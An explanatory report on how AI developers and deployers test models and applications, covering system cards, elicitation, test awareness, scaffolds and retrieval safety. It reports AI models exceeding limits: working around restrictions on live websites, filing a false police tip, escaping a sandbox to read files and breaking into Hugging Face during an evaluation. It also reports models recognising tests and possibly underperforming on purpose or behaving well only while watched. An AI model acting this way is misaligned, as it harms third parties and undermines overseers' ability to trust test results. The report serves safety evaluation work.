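# How safety testing differs for developers and deployers of AI models: breadth and depth

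## Models, applications and the organisations that test them

Safety testing gathers evidence about how an AI system behaves so that people can judge what harm it might do. Much of it concerns general-purpose models such as GPT-5, Claude or Gemini, which can summarise a letter, write code or answer a chemistry question. The companies that train these models test them before release, and hospitals, banks and public agencies that use them may run their own tests.

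Developers and deployers of AI models both call their work safety testing and share most of their tools, but they look for different things. A company that trains a model cannot know everything its customers will do with it, so it has to test widely. A hospital that deploys the model usually has one job in mind, so it needs detailed evidence about that job, gathered on its own records and with its own staff.

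### Model, application, deployment

A model is the trained network itself. An office worker cannot do much with it until someone adds instructions, documents, filters and a screen to type into. The result is an application. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research to which over 100 experts contributed, classes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other software.

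The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the usual parts of an application built on a large language model (LLM). A system prompt gives the model its standing instructions. Filters, which engineers often call guardrails, screen what users type and what the model answers. Many applications also have a search step that fetches passages from a store of documents for the model to draw on. The scaffold is everything around the model that shapes its behaviour, from the instructions to the search step.

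Each part can fail by itself. If the search step fetches the wrong patient's letter, even an excellent model will summarise the wrong letter. IMDA also describes an application that gives the right answer even though its search step returned irrelevant documents. Testers who look only at the answer will miss that fault. IMDA therefore recommends testing the whole application from the outside and then its parts, either one at a time or by switching a part off and observing what changes.

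A deployment is an application in use with particular users, data, rules and supervision. If two hospitals use the same summarising tool, there are two deployments. In the first, a consultant reads each summary next to the full record. In the second, a tired junior doctor on a night shift reads only the summary. An error is more dangerous in the second hospital, even though the software is the same.

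### Developer, integrator, deployer

The developer trains the model and releases it to others. The integrator builds an application on a model that someone else trained, and the deployer uses the application in its own work. In the simplest arrangement, these are three separate organisations, such as an AI company, a medical software firm and a hospital.

In practice, one organisation can hold more than one role. A bank with its own engineers may rent access to a model and build its own tool, which makes it both integrator and deployer. Developers also use AI systems inside their own companies, as Bengio and colleagues point out, and one firm can then hold every role. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) similarly notes that in simple systems a single entity may use, host and integrate a program. Chains can also be longer, as when one company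 builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's finished system.

The terms for these roles vary between documents. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) uses "deployer" for whoever adapts a model to a specific use, which is the integrator's work as defined above. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the European Union's AI Act distinguishes between model providers, system providers and deployers.

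No single organisation in the AI supply chain has complete knowledge of a system. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* notes that users understand best what they will do with the AI and what would follow if it failed, but may know nothing of limitations discovered earlier in the chain. Most attention has gone to the developer's part of the chain. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of integrated systems, cites a 2025 count in which more than 57 per cent of responsible-AI measures addressed the model and only 3 per cent the full system. To address that gap, the AI Verify Foundation (2025) in Singapore ran a pilot that paired 17 deployers of generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms.

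### A hospital and a bank

A hospital might want a tool that reads a patient's letters, notes and test results and writes a summary of about a page for the clinician who is about to see that patient. The tool can make two basic kinds of error. It can leave out something relevant that the record contains (an omission), or it can make an unsupported claim, which the record either does not contain (a hallucination) or contradicts (an inaccuracy). A missing penicillin allergy and an invented heart condition are both dangerous, but a clinician may be more likely to notice the invented condition because it appears in the summary.

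The hospital therefore wants to know how often its clinicians will miss an error in these summaries of its records that then changes a patient's care.

A bank's monitoring software raises an alert when a payment looks like money laundering or a customer's name resembles one on a sanctions list. Analysts close the alerts that turn out to be innocent and escalate the rest for investigation. A compliance tool built on a language model could collect the facts behind an alert, draft an explanation and suggest how to handle the alert. Such tools exist, and outside firms test them. *The What, Why and How of Generative AI Application Testing*, a white paper from the testing company Resaro, includes financial-crime compliance among its four case studies.

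The bank needs to know how many suspicious alerts its analysts will wrongly close if they use the tool, and whether the tool leaves a record good enough to explain each decision to a regulator. Average accuracy is a poor measure of either. If most alerts are innocent, a tool that recommended closing all of them would be right most of the time but would miss every suspicious one.

The company that trained the model used in both tools has to consider a much wider range of uses. It needs to know whether the model could cause or assist serious harm, whoever uses it, including people who will use it in ways nobody at the company has thought of.

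### The basic tools

All these organisations use the same few methods. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. IMDA compares it to an exam, with a question paper, a grading scale and a grader. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail, by people or by another AI model that keeps refining its attacks. It can find weaknesses that nobody thought to test for in a benchmark.

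In expert review, specialists judge the outputs, often against a reference standard, a set of answers or judgements that experts have already agreed. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) describes expert judges as highly valid but slow, expensive and hard to scale. A cheaper alternative is a model judge, a language model that scores another system's outputs. It can score thousands of answers, but IMDA warns that such judges can vary from run to run and can favour longer answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

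A trial in use gives people a realistic task to do with the application. One type is the uplift study, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as comparing how people do a task with and without the AI. After release, the organisation monitors the application by collecting user feedback and performance figures, so that it can find and fix problems that earlier tests missed.

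A pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) shows how three of these tools differ when testers apply them to the same sort of product. In one scenario, the product was a meal planner. In the first test, evaluators sent it fixed prompts, such as a request for hamburgers and hot dogs suitable for someone with a nut allergy. In the second, red-teamers tried to trick it into recommending prohibited ingredients. In the third, ordinary testers planned a meal around their own diets and then reported, among other things, how likely they were to cook it. NIST calls the fixed-prompt exercise "model testing", although the evaluators were testing a whole application.

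### Three questions under one name

Testing an AI for safety can mean asking what it can do, what it tends to do, or whether it is reliable enough for a given job. Each question needs different evidence.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A model that refuses a request, or fails because the request is badly worded, may therefore still have the capability. Testers try to draw out the most a model can do by improving the prompts, supplying tools or allowing more computing time, a process called elicitation. Without it, they may report that a dangerous capability is absent when they only failed to find it.

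A model's propensity is what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has an age or gender bias. It could find the best allocation, but because of its bias it produces unfair or inefficient ones.

The same paper puts the difference into mathematics. A standard model of exam performance gives the probability of success on a task as

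P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability overtakes difficulty. When θ equals b, the chance of success is one half, and more ability always raises it. But both too much and too little of a propensity can do damage, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves, one rising past a lower limit and one falling past an upper limit, and rescale the result so that it peaks at 1 in the middle.

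Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30, and a 1 per cent chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5. A reckless system takes the 1 per cent chance and an overcautious one takes the certain $10, so both do worse on average than if they had taken the 50 per cent chance. Improving either system's arithmetic may not lead it to choose better.

Ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to give a view without the necessary information, matters a great deal to the hospital and the bank. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes it among the 28 tendencies for which it provides test materials. If a summary template has a heading for allergies and the record never mentions any, a tool with this tendency might write "no known allergies", which sounds harmless but is a different claim from "the record does not say".

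Reliability is a separate matter again. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation and nuclear engineering to break it into four parts:

- consistency, or whether the system gives the same result when the same task comes round again;
- robustness, or whether it copes when a tool breaks or someone words the request differently;
- predictability, or whether its stated confidence tells users when it is likely to fail;
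- safety in a narrow sense, or how bad the consequences are when it does fail.

Rabanser and colleagues write about agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, but their distinctions also apply to simpler applications. Suppose two summarising tools each get 80 per cent of records right. The first fails on the same fifth of the records every time, perhaps those with scanned handwriting, while the second has a one-in-five chance of failing on any record. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs that succeed, and then average over tasks. The first tool scores 1, because p is always either 0 or 1, and the second scores 0.36. A hospital could learn to keep scanned handwriting away from the first tool, but it could not avoid the second tool's errors in this way.

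How reliable an application must be depends on its job, and IMDA says that no universal baseline can apply to all applications. An invented detail that does little harm in a poetry generator could lead to an injury in a clinic. Before it can set a pass mark, the deployer therefore needs a written statement of intended use, which sets out the task, users, inputs and limits for which it approves the application. It is often difficult to tell whether a developer's results for the model alone can replace some of the evidence that the application meets that mark.

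### Breadth and depth

Breadth is how many kinds of ability, use and danger an evaluation covers. Depth is how closely it examines one use, which depends on whether the inputs are realistic, the scoring identifies specific errors, there are enough cases, and the test includes the real workflow.

IMDA uses "breadth" and "depth" in roughly these senses when it advises on how much to test. Depth there includes repeating tests, looking at the worst scores as well as the average, and trying subtle variations and edge cases. Elsewhere in the same guide, "depth" refers to a different property, either the expertise a question demands or the severity of a harm. A very hard multiple-choice question about pharmacology, for example, does not help show what happens when a tool summarises a real drug history.

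Breadth and depth are independent, so an evaluation can have both or neither, as four possible tests show.

| | Little depth | Much depth |
|---|---|---|
| **Little breadth** | Ten invented patient records, summarised once each and skimmed by a project manager | Several hundred real records from one hospital, with clinicians checking every statement and repeated runs on awkward cases |
| **Much breadth** | A multiple-choice exam across law, medicine, history and physics | The hospital's close study, repeated with suitable experts for twenty different uses |

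The multiple-choice exam resembles MMLU, a well-known benchmark of general knowledge. It is useful for comparing models but contains no patient records to summarise. The ten invented records are easier to misjudge because they come from the right field and look like the real task. A buyer could easily mistake this demonstration for a thorough test.

In practice, testers have to trade breadth against depth because money, and above all specialists' time, is limited. Bordes and colleagues observe that test sets of fewer than 1,000 examples allow deep analysis but give limited statistical power, and are common where expert evaluation is expensive, while sets above 100,000 require automation. A clinician who spends twenty minutes checking each summary can check about three an hour. Testing twenty uses this way would take twenty such efforts, most of them requiring a different kind of expert.

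## Why developers test across a model's whole range of abilities

Developers test widely because they do not know how people will use a model, dangerous abilities can appear without anyone training for them, one release reaches a great many people, and nobody can take back a model once its files are public.

### The case for breadth

People already use a single model for more tasks than any developer could test. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of its newest models, lists some of what the models did in testing before release. They designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, and turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Most customers will want the models for more ordinary tasks, and Anthropic cannot know in advance what those tasks will be.

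Like other older AI systems, a credit-scoring program does one job, and its builder often works closely with the lender that will use it. As Wang, Selbst and colleagues point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2026), both can therefore foresee most of the harm it might do. A general-purpose model can score credit too, but it can also write children's stories, draft contracts and produce computer code, and each use carries different dangers.

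Models can also develop abilities that nobody trained them for. Developers begin by training a language model to predict missing words in enormous amounts of text. To do this well, the model builds an internal representation of language, which it can then use for tasks it was never trained on. Harmful abilities can arise in the same way. A model that has learnt to repair faulty code, for example, has also learnt a good deal about how to attack it. Training can produce unintended habits too. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites research on OpenAI's o3 model, which began to reason about how testers would score its work during training meant only to improve its abilities.

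Rare faults matter more when a model has many users. OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, to all subscribers on four ChatGPT plans and to companies that build their own applications. If a model does something harmful in one conversation in 10,000, a test of a few hundred conversations would probably miss it, but it would happen about 1,000 times a day in a service with ten million daily conversations.

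Only some model releases are irreversible. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, and Wang and colleagues note that these models are then freely accessible anywhere in the world. The weights of Claude and GPT stay on computers that the developer or its partners control, so the developer can tighten the filters or withdraw the model, although it cannot undo what users have already done with it. The case for finding dangers before release is therefore strongest for models with public weights.

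Developers cannot test every use of a model, so they test a wide sample of its ordinary abilities and search hard for a short list of harms serious enough to change how they release the model.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, give a statistical argument for the wide sampling. They imagine a pool of all the tasks a model might meet and define its generality as its average score over that pool:

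G(M) = E[f(M, t)],

where f(M, t) is the score of model M on a task t picked at random. They then show that the bound on the error of such an estimate shrinks by a factor of about √n when n tasks replace one. A hundred tasks would make it about ten times tighter.

This works only if the tested tasks are a fair sample of the pool, but designers choose benchmark tasks partly because they are easy to score. An average also hides rare dangers, as it would with the bank's alerts, so developers look for the one task in a thousand on which a model would help someone build a weapon.

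### What a system card covers

Developers publish the results in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 came out in September and runs to more than 200 pages. Version 5.2 followed in November, and its card has much the same structure.

Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with filters that block risky work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. It relaxes some of those filters in Mythos, which it offers to organisations it has vetted. Anthropic tests Mythos to learn what the model can do, and tests Fable to learn what the public will experience.

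The chapter on general ability takes up about 40 pages and covers subjects including coding, mathematics, science, office work, law and languages. Healthcare gets two pages and two benchmarks. The chapter's results mostly help customers choose a model. On coding tasks, for example, the new version matched or beat Fable 5 at roughly half the cost per task. The results also help in judging risk, because Anthropic tracks a combined index of ability scores from one model to the next, and a jump above the trend would be a reason to investigate further.

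Anthropic has set two thresholds for dangerous knowledge in chemistry and biology. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that version 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It therefore released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

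For version 5.2, Anthropic ran an exercise with two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth elements, each with 16 participants. Thirteen participants in the first scenario and 14 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic again decided that the model fell short of CB-2. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes these results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher number would have changed it. The complaint is fair, because outsiders cannot check how Anthropic got from the evidence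 to its decision without a stated pass mark.

Version 5.1 was the strongest model at cybersecurity that Anthropic had released, so the company gave Fable's filters a wider safety margin, knowing that they would block some harmless work. OpenAI also took extra precautions with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that a model at this level, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections and at first gave only a group of testers access to the most advanced abilities. A developer can go further and withhold a model from the public altogether. Anthropic did so in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it described in its *System Card* (2026) that month and made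 available only to a limited set of partners.

The autonomy tests measure, among other things, how far a model could take over or speed up AI research. Anthropic rated this risk as low for version 5.1, which it considered much less capable than its human researchers, and tests by METR, an independent evaluator, were consistent with that view. Anthropic's decision not to apply its threshold for this risk to version 5.2 was more contentious. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3, and Mowshowitz thought the decision was wrong. On November 10, the day after the release, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Test results were only part of this later decision, which Anthropic made because of what it expected from future models and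 not what it had observed in current ones.

OpenAI assesses the same danger, which it calls self-improvement. Of two models that it released together, GPT-6.2 Astra reached the "High" level in these tests and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did not. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) shows more clearly than most which test was used for which decision, because it lists the evaluations for each threshold separately from those that are only informative.

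The honesty results are the most likely to interest a hospital. On factual questions answered from memory, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score hardly changed. For example, if a score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, a model with 60 right, 10 wrong and 30 unanswered gets 50, and so does one with 70 right, 20 wrong and 10 unanswered. A student revising for an exam might prefer the second model, but a clinician reading about allergies would be safer with the first.

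Anthropic also found Mythos 5.1 more willing than recent models to follow instructions to state something false when the model judged the falsehood fairly harmless. Such findings inform the company's assessment of alignment risk, the danger that a model will pursue goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic raised its rating of that risk from "very low" to "low", but it attributed the change to a series of recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

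Refusal tests check whether a model helps with harmful requests and whether it refuses harmless ones. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It did better on Anthropic's website, where standing safety instructions accompany every conversation. A developer can use such a result to decide whether to retrain the model, add a filter or rewrite the instructions. For example, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI adjusted what its GPT-6.2 models would refuse after it noticed that users could more easily trick them into helping with high-risk requests.

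### Drawing out the most a model can do

To elicit a dangerous ability, testers do what a determined attacker would do. They improve the prompts, supply tools, remove the safeguards and let the model try many times. Anthropic keeps "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have no safeguards, and can use them for these tests.

Repeated attempts alone can change the verdict. If a model succeeds on each attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

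1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that succeeds one time in five has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. That is enough for an attacker who can tell when an attempt has succeeded, for instance because the code runs.

A hospital needs every summary of a patient's record to be right, so it cannot generate ten and hope that one is. A tool that gets 90 per cent of summaries right has only a 35 per cent chance (0.9^10) of getting ten in a row right. A danger test measures the most a model can do with skilled help, while a reliability test measures what it usually does under ordinary conditions, so a score on one is a poor guide to the score on the other.

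The wording of a test also affects its result. Li and colleagues examined whether models can tell a test from real use by showing each model a transcript and asking questions about it, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. Earlier researchers had chosen five questions that worked well on one model and used them on all the others. Li and colleagues instead tried all 21,699 combinations of up to five questions from a pool of 20 on a sample of transcripts, to find the best set for each model. Questions that worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another, and the fixed set had understated models' ability by as much as 0.08, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

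In a reliability test, the same search would overstate how well the tool performs. Clinicians will use the one set of instructions that comes with their tool, so the test should use that set.

Elicitation can show that a model has an ability but can never fully prove that the model lacks one, because someone may find a better prompt or build a better tool after release. Developers who want to be safe therefore have to act before tests show that a model has crossed a threshold.

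### Test environments, specialists and containment

Broad testing depends on automation. With a model judge, a developer can run and score thousands of benchmark questions overnight. To test abilities that involve action, developers build agent environments, which are simulated computers or workplaces with files, software and a job to do. Tests in these environments take longer. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model completed 72.6 per cent of tasks and needed about 40 minutes for each.

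Some tests also call for outside specialists. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, three weeks before its release. OpenAI supplied several variants, including one without any biological safeguards and one with only the outer filters switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how an early variant with the filters off rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening, although earlier models had refused them with their filters off. OpenAI then provided an updated variant that refused every such request. With the filters on, the model had refused throughout, so a test of the finished product would not have revealed that the model itself provided little backup if the filters failed.

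An agent that can act in a simulated world may also find a way to act in the real one. Testers try to prevent this with a sandbox, a sealed environment meant to keep the model from reaching other systems. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's November 2026 summary of its precautions, begins with sandboxes during research, well before any customer has access.

Sandboxes sometimes fail to contain a model, and testers sometimes give a model internet access because a task needs it. In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which disclosed that Claude models had taken actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.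 In one case Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that was about a year old, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Smaller and older models therefore need containment too.

In a milder example from the September system card, an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 use a weakness in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

Sealing off a test from live websites makes it less like the conditions in which customers will use the model, and the differences may help the model recognise that it is being tested.

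### Full marks and recognised tests

Models now get full or nearly full marks on many of the tests that developers rely on. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, 99.9 per cent on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 and 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of cyberattack skills. Researchers call such tests saturated. A saturated test still shows that a model can do everything in it, but not how much more the model can do or whether the next model is more dangerous.

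A test may not give a developer a clear answer. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1, with its safeguards removed, could run a campaign to manipulate public opinion. The score fell within the range for the company's second tier of harmful manipulation. But Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and the people being manipulated were simulated.

Models' ability to recognise tests is a more serious problem because it could affect almost every result. Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and calculated how often each model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, while guessing would score 0.5. The newest model in each of the three companies' families scored highest in that family. Current models may be better still. According to Mowshowitz,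 OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra.

A model that knows it is in a test might behave unusually well. It might also hide a dangerous ability by failing on purpose, or behave badly because it has concluded that nothing in the simulation is real. Developers cannot simply add a correction to the score because they do not know whether it is too high or too low.

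Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked. They did not measure how often models do so unprompted, or how often it affects their behaviour. But they cite experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal signals for this recognition, and its behaviour on safety tests changed. This is fairly direct evidence that recognition can distort results.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the released product, did so 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The improvement may well be real, but Mowshowitz considers GPT-6 Astra highly aware of tests, and a model that recognises this kind of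 test could pass by showing restraint only while it is being tested.

More realistic tests may help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an attempt to forecast misbehaviour by simulating deployment with internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding tool. Such material should be harder for a model to distinguish from real work, but the developer needs realistic material for every use it cares about.

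### Target, scope and reproducibility

Wang and colleagues agree with developers that nobody can foresee all the uses of a general-purpose model, but they draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that if the uses are unknown, tests of the model alone cannot show much about the harm it will do.

They compare such tests with those for a system built to do one task. The builder of a credit-scoring program can set aside some past loans, have the program predict which borrowers repaid, and compare the predictions with what happened. The test has a clear target because everyone knows what the program is for, and its scope is limited because the program will only process loan applications. Another tester with the same loans and measure can reproduce the result.

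According to Wang and colleagues, a general-purpose model is not trained for a particular task, so testers measure broad qualities such as "reasoning", often with multiple-choice questions that look little like real work. Users can type anything, and customers adapt the model with their own instructions and further training, after which it may behave quite differently on what seems to be the same task. Many harms depend on the people and institutions around the model, and a test that leaves them out cannot detect those harms. Wang and colleagues say that regulating at the level of the general-purpose model produces rules that are broad in scope but shallow in substance.

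Developers can fairly reply that nobody else is in a position to catch certain dangers. A hospital will test its summarising tool, but someone who wants to use a model to make a weapon will not test it for safety. Some harm can also happen before a model has any deployers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an evaluation, and developers use new models inside their own companies before selling them.

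Wang and colleagues accept part of this. They would allow regulation based on a model's technical properties when three conditions hold: rules about particular uses would be impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself, and the rule's benefits outweigh its harms. They consider early intervention particularly important for catastrophic or irreversible damage, because a later court case may not remedy it.

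Their objection is also weaker against a test for one specific danger than against a general exam. CB-2 gives Anthropic's biology exercise a specific target, and its two scenarios limit the scope. The exercise is still hard to reproduce because it relied on 32 people's work and on graders' opinions, and another group of experts might have produced different scores. Tests also change quickly. OpenAI (2026) noted in the GPT-6 Astra card's change log on September 22, less than three weeks after the release, that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations.

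For dangers of this kind, an imperfect test of the model is better than none, because no later test can replace it. This reasoning does not apply to everyday errors, such as leaving an allergy out of a patient's summary. The hospital, unlike the developer, can test for these errors with a clear target and a limited scope.

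## Whether a model's test results hold for an application built on it

Checking summaries takes clinicians' time, so the hospital would save a great deal of work if it could rely on the developer's existing tests. The developer may report that its model rarely invents facts. Whether the same is true of a summarising tool built on the model depends on how much the model's behaviour changes when it is used in an application.

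### The argument that model tests are not enough

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behaviour of a deployed system as

B = f(M, S, C),

where M is the model, S is the scaffold and C is the context, which includes the users, the kind of work and the arrangements for supervision.

Their example is a pair of clinical tools that use the same model. Tool A passes each question straight to the model and shows the user its first answer. Tool B makes the model ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. When a user asks about a drug interaction, Tool A answers without asking for more information, while Tool B points out which patient details are missing and makes no recommendation until the user provides them.

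A test of the model alone gives the same result for both tools, because M is the same in each. But the tools behave differently, so that result cannot be right about both. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem, because the tester has not measured enough to determine B. The tester must either fix S and C, which limits the results to that one arrangement, or show that S and C make no difference to B.

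The logic is sound, but it does not show how much S and C matter. The model's test results may still be useful to the hospital even if they do not settle how the application will perform. If scaffolds typically raised a model's error rate from 2 per cent to 2.1 per cent, the hospital could ignore the problem, but it could not if they raised the rate to 10 per cent.

Vishwarupe and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the gap matters in practice. They first audited 16 well-known benchmarks for eight features of the interaction between a person and an AI system. Two outside coders scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on whether it measured each feature. All 16 scored 0 on "verification support", meaning that none measured whether an answer helps the user check it, for example by citing a source or admitting uncertainty. Only one scored above 0 for measuring whether users can steer how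 the model goes about a task.

This gap matters to the hospital because a clinician who can click on a sentence in a summary and see the letter it came from is more likely to catch an invented diagnosis, yet none of these benchmarks would give a tool a higher score for offering that feature. However, the audit is small, and its criteria come largely from research on how people interact with computers. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that criteria from another field would have exposed different gaps.

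They then tested three models with four sets of instructions. One set made the model a plain chatbot. The others told it to ask clarifying questions first, to propose a plan and wait for approval, or to state its confidence and assumptions and suggest ways to check the answer. Under each set, each model responded to 15 prompts about medicine, law and technology, which produced 180 transcripts. Two coders scored them without knowing which instructions the model had received.

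On the 12 prompts that left out information the model needed, the checking instructions raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score for verification support from 0.42 to 2.00, the highest possible. GPT-4o scored 0.33 under all four sets of instructions. Llama 4 Scout scored 1.25 as a plain chatbot and 0.50 with the checking instructions, but the differences between its four scores were not statistically significant.

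These numbers are rough because each average comes from 12 transcripts, and they measure how well an answer supports checking, not how much harm it might do. They do show that instructions that work well with one model may do nothing for another, so an integrator that switches to a newer or cheaper model cannot assume its old instructions will still work.

The experiment also undermines Vishwarupe and colleagues' own claim that evidence from a lower level, such as a test of the model's answers, gives only an upper bound on what anyone can say about the deployed system. A plain test of Claude would have put its verification support at 0.42, but a better scaffold raised it to 2.00, so an application can be better than tests of its model suggest, as well as worse.

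### How much a scaffold changes

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured the effect of scaffolds on a much larger scale, with six models and 60,112 scored answers. The questions came from four benchmarks that cover bias, truthfulness, refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds. One let the model work in steps with simple tools such as a calculator. Another had a second copy of the model criticise the first draft. The third, map-reduce, split the question into parts, had the model answer each part separately, and combined the answers.

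When the models answered directly, 75.9 per cent of their answers were safe. The step-by-step scaffold and the critic each lowered that share by 0.8 percentage points, and neither changed any model's overall score by 4 points or more. Map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points.

Some of that larger fall may be an artefact of the test. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually split up the questions without passing on the answer options to the model. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that changing a question from multiple-choice to open-ended could alone move safety scores by about 5 to 20 points, partly because the two formats need different scoring methods. But real applications can lose information in the same way. A tool that splits up a long medical record to summarise it might put a prescription in one piece and the patient's allergy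 to it in another.

Individual models also differ widely from the average. Map-reduce cut Claude Opus 4.6's overall score from 85.2 to 69.7 per cent, while Llama 4 Maverick's rose slightly, from 67.0 to 67.9. If a company chose Opus for its 18-point lead and then put it in this scaffold, the lead would shrink to less than 2 points. On the sycophancy questions alone, Opus lost 16.8 points and Llama gained 18.8.

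The identifiability argument is stronger for some applications than for others. Results for the model alone were a fairly good guide to results with the scaffold when the scaffold passed the whole question to the model, but a poor guide when it broke the question into parts. However, Gringras used simple scaffolds, and unlike many commercial applications, none of them searched for documents.

### Adding documents

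An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, found that models often give less safe answers when they have documents to rely on, even trustworthy ones. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means adding a search step.) They put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, first without documents and then with the five Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant. A model judged whether each answer was safe. Eight of the 11 models behaved markedly differently with documents, and unsafe answers increased sharply.

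An and colleagues also checked whether the documents themselves contained harmful answers. The percentages of unsafe answers for five of the models were as follows.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |

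Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B look equally safe in the first column, but when given safe documents, Llama gave unsafe answers about 11 times as often as Claude. A deployer that saw only the developers' results would have had no reason to prefer one to the other.

Unsafe documents did more damage than safe ones, but the search returned them for only 5.3 per cent of questions. Llama's overall rate of unsafe answers was therefore

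0.947 × 7.9 + 0.053 × 31.5 ≈ 7.5 + 1.7 = 9.2 per cent,

and about four-fifths of its unsafe answers came with safe documents. A deployer that carefully removed every harmful document would still have most of the problem.

An and colleagues read some of these answers to see what went wrong. In one, the model turned a passage about how police track vehicles by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. In others, it added harmful details from its own knowledge, despite instructions to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training teaches models to refuse harmful questions, but that a request to summarise sources differs enough from such questions to bypass this training.

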